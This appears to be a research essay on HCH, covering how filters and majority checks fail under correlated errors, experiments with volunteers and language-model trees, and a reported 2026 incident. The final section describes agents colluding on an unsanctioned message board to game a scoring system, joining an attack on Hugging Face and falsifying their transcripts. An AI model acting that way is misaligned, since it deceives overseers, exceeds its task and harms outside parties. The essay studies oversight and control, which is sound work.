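We can infer that a goal produced by selection among ideas would cause the same difficulty. A phrase might survive in the tree because it brings people back, even though nothing in the phrase shows this and no one who repeats it knows it. That information is in the history of which phrases spread and which disappeared, so a filter that examined one transcript might be unable to recover it.

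### How often the checks would fail

Suppose a run of HCH goes bad once in a million times, and checking its transcript takes 100 times as many questions as producing it. A check then has 100 times as many opportunities to go bad, so it fails about once in 10,000 times. If p is this probability and the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

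or about 3 in 100 million. Shah gives the chance of a bad computation getting through as k²ε², where k is the relative cost of a check and ε is the failure rate of a run. This leaves out the factor of 3, which comes from the three possible pairs of checks.

The result is about 33 times better than the original one in a million. In one respect this understates the improvement, because a failed check lets out a bad answer only if the run has also gone bad. But a bad run may cause the checks to fail, so it would be unwise to multiply the two probabilities. Checks that take more questions help less. If a check took 1,000 times as many questions as the run, it would fail one time in 1,000, and the majority would be wrong about three times in a million.

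All this assumes that the checks fail for unrelated reasons. In the next table, each check still fails one time in 10,000, but some of the failures affect all three checks at once.

| Share of each check's failures that affect all three | Chance that the majority fails |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 13 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

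If only 1% of the failures have a shared cause, the whole improvement disappears. If Hugh is deterministic, three checks with the same wording will give the same answer, so they are no better than one. The checks need different wording, different people or some randomness.

Majority voting can make failure more likely when the problem is in the input. Suppose the survey contains a passage that misleads Hugh 90% of the time, even when he reads it as a checker. It will mislead at least two of three checkers 97% of the time. Voting helps only when each checker is more likely to be right than wrong about the case in front of him.

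Shah summarized Christiano's answer tentatively, saying that he particularly didn't understand this part. As he understood it, Christiano hoped that any malicious computation would have to run on top of well-meaning humans, so only a small part of the whole could be malicious. A small version of filtered-HCH could then examine that part, because the attack would need more participants than the small version has. This might work against an elaborate program spread over a million copies. But it is hard to see how it would stop a single page that persuades everyone who reads it, because such a page needs only one reader. The checkers would have to examine the page without any of them reading all of it, which again requires something like meta-execution.

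### Which structures are easiest to check

A question-only tree is the easiest to record. Its transcript contains everything any participant saw, so an inspector can compare each reply with the messages it was based on. If Hugh is deterministic, the inspector can also ask a suspicious question again separately and get the same answer.

But the inspector also has to understand the combined effect of the exchanges. Ought worried that every copy might act sensibly on what he could see while the computation as a whole went wrong. The "reflect" command would let other copies examine the record, but each could see only a small part of it. Ought suspected that this would make a large computation hard to understand for the same reasons that any complex problem is hard to solve in pieces. A tree might already have to be good at solving difficult problems before it could check how it solves them.

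Spot checks would find only common faults. If 1,000 exchanges out of a billion are bad, a random sample of a million has a 63% chance of including at least one. If only one exchange is bad, the chance is 0.1%. If the tree is running a harmful program in tiny steps, there may be no bad exchange to find.

If messages can contain pointers, the transcript must also include the data they point to and record who opened it. As long as nobody can change that data, an inspector can still see exactly what each copy saw. Text that a copy passed on without opening can't have influenced him, which makes it easier to find out why he replied as he did. But a filter would have to examine everything the final answer points to, including text that no participant had opened.

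Memory that many people edit is probably the hardest to check, because the inspector needs every past version of every note and a record of who read which version. If 500 participants have edited the note about waiting before a move, each edit may look like a small improvement in the wording. The inspector can see the note drifting towards whatever brings people back only by comparing the whole series of edits with the record of who returned.

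The calculation also becomes much less favourable. Suppose the note developed over 1,000 runs of a million questions each. To explain how its contents arose, the checkers have to examine a billion questions instead of a million. A check takes 100 times as many questions as it examines, so a single check now takes 100,000 times as many as one run. By the same reasoning as before, a single check fails about 10% of the time, and the majority of three independent checks fails nearly 3% of the time.

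The checks are unlikely to be independent, though, if the checkers use the same memory store as everyone else. A checker who looks in the store for guidance may find the note about waiting, and then approve the advice because it agrees with the note. The operators could keep the checkers out of the store and show them its notes only as part of the transcript, but the checkers are copies of Hugh, so the note would still sound sensible to them.

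## Evidence from people and language models

Nobody can run HCH to see whether such checks would work, but volunteers and language models have worked together in small systems that resemble it. Researchers built these systems mostly to test whether a group of limited workers could get the right answer. None of the studies described here was designed to detect a goal that no participant held, so they provide only indirect evidence about emergent agency.

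### People with a few minutes each

In late 2018, Ought tried two methods of connecting volunteers who each had only a few minutes for a task. Ought (2018) reports about 50 hours of work with each method.

An application called Mosaic ran a question tree with pointers. Each participant saw one question, could ask sub-questions, and usually had 90 seconds. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One person working alone needs five to ten minutes for such a question, but the tree needed at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time.

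An application called Relay instead had players share a workspace. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, using a shared document and a code editor, and then left it to the next player. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They solved four puzzles, though only 25 received at least five attempts.

The shared notes caused some of the trouble, because some players spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players made more progress when the notes gave them a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code lasted to the end because it was so hard to find in ten minutes. A false note could last in a shared store for the same reason, even if it served no goal.

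Players also started marking their notes to tell later players what to read and what to ignore, though nobody had asked them to. So unplanned habits can arise in a shared workspace within a few dozen turns, but this one was useful and everyone could see what it was for.

We can't tell from these results whether a tree works better than a shared workspace, because the two groups had different tasks. The volunteers also weren't much like copies of Hugh, since they had different knowledge and habits and could discuss strategy outside the task. Ought wanted the same people to come back each week so that they could build up expertise, whereas each copy of Hugh starts afresh.

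### Judges who see one piece of an argument

Ought then turned from producing answers to checking them, which is closer to the job of a filter. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. One expert was honest and the other was trying to deceive. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to another judge, who chose between a new pair of answers in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

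Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one tree for over two months, completing 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, and never reached a verdict on the top-level question.

Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people played and learned from the results. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many suited only this game, so Ought's staff decided to design the strategies themselves. This is weak evidence that effective strategies don't appear quickly in a tree, even when people are trying to find them. If nobody were trying to improve the ideas, selection among them might need many more attempts, although a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ participants would provide them.

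Ought (2020) reports a later experiment that tested whether judges could check an argument without any of them seeing all of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four judges assessed each step, and the system rejected the whole argument if any step seemed too weak.

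The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim were right 55% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 65% with one layer of quotations, and 69% with smaller claims between the main claim and the quotations. In that last version, the system accepted one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones.

These figures depend on the settings Ought used to combine the judgments, which it chose after seeing the results. Other settings gave 59% or 55% for the deepest arguments. Ought said the data didn't show whether the extra layer helped.

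The judges' mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called them "rich kids" and "brats", which supports the claim when read on its own. The rest of the review suggested that they were adults, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. In one setting, judges wrongly accepted nine false claims, and they had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

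A filter in HCH would face the same difficulty, because a checker who sees only one step often can't tell that something important is missing. The deceptive arguments here also had at most a few steps and came from people who knew they were deceiving, whereas a misleading pattern in HCH might develop over thousands of exchanges without anyone intending it.

### Is HCH like a bureaucracy?

We have far more experience of companies and government departments than of question trees. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people are optimistic about HCH partly because they misunderstand why large organisations work badly. In his experience, most people in these organisations mean well. He thinks the organisations mainly lack good ways to divide problems. People rarely find a new way to divide a problem so that each part can be worked on without knowledge of the others.

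Having more staff doesn't necessarily help. If Hugh knows too little about roofs to recognise a good surveyor, he probably can't recognise someone who could choose one for him either. And if his question doesn't express what he wants, the copies below him may thoroughly answer the wrong question.

Wei Dai objected that people in real institutions have a reason to exaggerate their contributions, while copies with the same values would not. He argued that economists' explanations of waste in organisations depend on people having different interests, so most of the waste might disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. He was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but wanted to know why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

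Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't trying to claim credit but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted one another, yet they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would estimate the risk of infection from an activity and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. This saved a great deal of negotiation because people could see from the price how much risk their plans posed to the others. Dai answered that HCH could work out such effects on others in detail, since its labour is free.

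One commenter suggested that HCH, unlike a company, could spend over 99% of its effort on avoiding mistakes, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. If Hugh were cautious, the tree might then report that it couldn't answer instead of confidently giving a wrong answer. Wentworth thought this required Hugh to know what to ask the teams to check. If the tree overlooked an important question, its answers might not reveal that anything was missing.

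Most of this exchange is about competence, and the comparison with organisations seems fair on that point. Copies of Hugh would share his values but would still have to explain things to one another. Ought's trees of volunteers worked slowly and overlooked evidence, which fits Wentworth's account. But the volunteers were inexperienced, so their results don't show how well people with practice would do.

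The comparison is weaker for goals, because copies of Hugh have no wages or promotions to compete for. But Wentworth described a mechanism that needs no self-interest, in which people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, often without meaning to. Answers that omit their weaknesses are more convincing, so they may be passed further up the tree. If Hugh had this habit, every copy of him would too. That would favour overconfident answers, but the tree wouldn't have a goal unless something also adapted those answers to a particular outcome.

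### Language models that call copies

Researchers can build far larger trees with language models than with volunteers, and can change the connections between workers while keeping the workers the same. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system close to HCH with pointers to data. The system stores the user's text in a programming environment and gives the top model only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reading more. The model writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls, and the code can store their replies for later use. The environment lasts for one task, so nothing carries over to the next user.

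The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, a model from 2025. In the document search, the system had to answer questions using 1,000 documents. In the pair comparison, it had to examine nearly every pair of entries in a much shorter text.

| Arrangement | Document search | Pair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Whole text in view, with calls to other models | 0.0 | 28.4 |
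| Text in storage, no calls | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in storage, one level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Text in storage, two levels | 92.0 | 65.5 |
| Text in storage, three levels | 92.0 | 76.0 |

For the document search, nearly all the gain came from storing the text outside the model's context. The documents contained at least six million tokens and GPT-5 could read only 272,000, so the task was impossible without storage. The score of a coding tool called OpenCode rose from 0 to 94 on the same task when the researchers put the documents in a file instead of in the model's context. Calls to other models helped much more with the pair comparison, where there was too much for one model to examine at once.

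These results support the earlier conclusion that pointers make a tree far more capable, even if its workers are no cleverer. But the pair comparison had only 20 questions, so the differences between levels are uncertain. The calls also went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so the workers weren't exact copies of the top model. And the top model kept a record of its earlier steps, which made it more like one Hugh with many assistants than a participant who takes a single step and disappears.

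Deeper trees didn't help every model. Zhang and colleagues found that adding levels made the results of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, slightly worse on average, because it often wrote faulty code and each level gave it more chances to do so. On one test about computer code, its score fell from 66 without calls to 44 with three levels.

How the model divided the task also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% with calls. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93% on the chess problems but fell from 26% to 5.6% on the mathematics problems. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32%. This fits Wentworth's view that good ways to divide a problem are hard to find, at least in some fields.

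Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger model working in this way. The small model's scores on unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%. It had learned habits of searching and dividing that were useful in other fields. Training on a tree's transcripts might therefore pass on bad habits just as widely, though the researchers didn't test this.

### A million steps without a mistake

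A long emulation in a question-only tree needs a way to handle mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time usually failed with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

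The researchers gave each move to a separate model call. The call received only what it needed for that move, and software took from its reply the move and the information for the next call. This is the same kind of chain as the one that moved a marker from 3 to 7, except that several calls voted on each step. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

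1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99% of the time, a chain that relied on a single vote per move would typically fail after about 100 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move would give it about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, and requiring a lead of four would raise that to about 99%. The real system completed every move correctly, using relatively small models.

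Voting, like the filter's three checks, helps only if separate calls can give different answers and the right answer is the most likely one. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by discarding replies that showed signs of trouble, such as a faulty format, because the reasoning in them might be faulty too.

A chain of workers with very little information can reliably carry out a plan of a million steps. The workers were close to the "transistors" in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Meyerson and colleagues recommended tiny roles instead of human-sized jobs to exploit the "inherent machine-like nature" of language models. But people supplied the goal and the exact definition of a step, and the puzzle has a known solution. The experiment doesn't show whether a tree could find such a plan itself, or whether it would start to pursue one nobody requested.

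### Agents that found a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, intending each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research. They had access to the messages and to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

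Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. The board let them combine their efforts. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time.

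The board also helped a mistaken belief persist. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct final answers without doing the tasks, but they had concluded from a research paper that the scoring system would inspect their transcripts and reject these answers. As the investigators understood it, the scoring system did neither. Hundreds of agents nevertheless worked for days on ways to deceive it, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

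Nobody had assigned the agents this goal, but their recorded reasoning shows that they knew they were trying to cheat. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. The message board made them much better at pursuing a goal they already held. The goal therefore wasn't emergent in the sense that matters for HCH. The agents were more like the two copies of Hugh who agreed to give reassuring reports than like a tree with a goal that every participant would deny.

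The incident also shows that a reset may achieve little. OpenAI replaced the storage system on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests had started communicating again, and the agent that set up the main board didn't know about the others. Each new agent may have been inclined to look for help in the same way. Training may also have strengthened the habit, since OpenAI has said that agents used such boards during training from May onwards.

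Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. In the ideal HCH, the transcript is complete and accurate by definition, but a real system that relies on checking transcripts must also stop participants from altering them.

We can't infer from the incident what message boards would do in HCH, because the agents were trained systems with tendencies of their own and the investigation didn't cover how training had shaped their behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an internal model that the investigators called "highly persistent", and one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. A group of Hughs with the same message board might have reported it to OpenAI.

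The investigators also had no comparison group, because they analysed only agents that had used the board. Of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% soon joined in, but we don't know how many would have attacked anything if they had worked alone. Agents that looked for unusual ways to cheat may also have been more likely to find the board.

A controlled experiment could give the same model the same impossible tasks with no board, with a board erased after each task, and with a lasting board. If the agents cheated more with the lasting board, that would show only that it helped them pursue goals they already had. To look for an emergent goal, researchers would have to vary the effects of the notes. For example, they could launch more agents whenever certain notes appeared, and later change which notes had this effect. If the notes kept adapting to bring in more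 agents, although no agent's reasoning ever mentioned wanting them, that would be direct evidence of a goal that belonged to the system and not to its participants.
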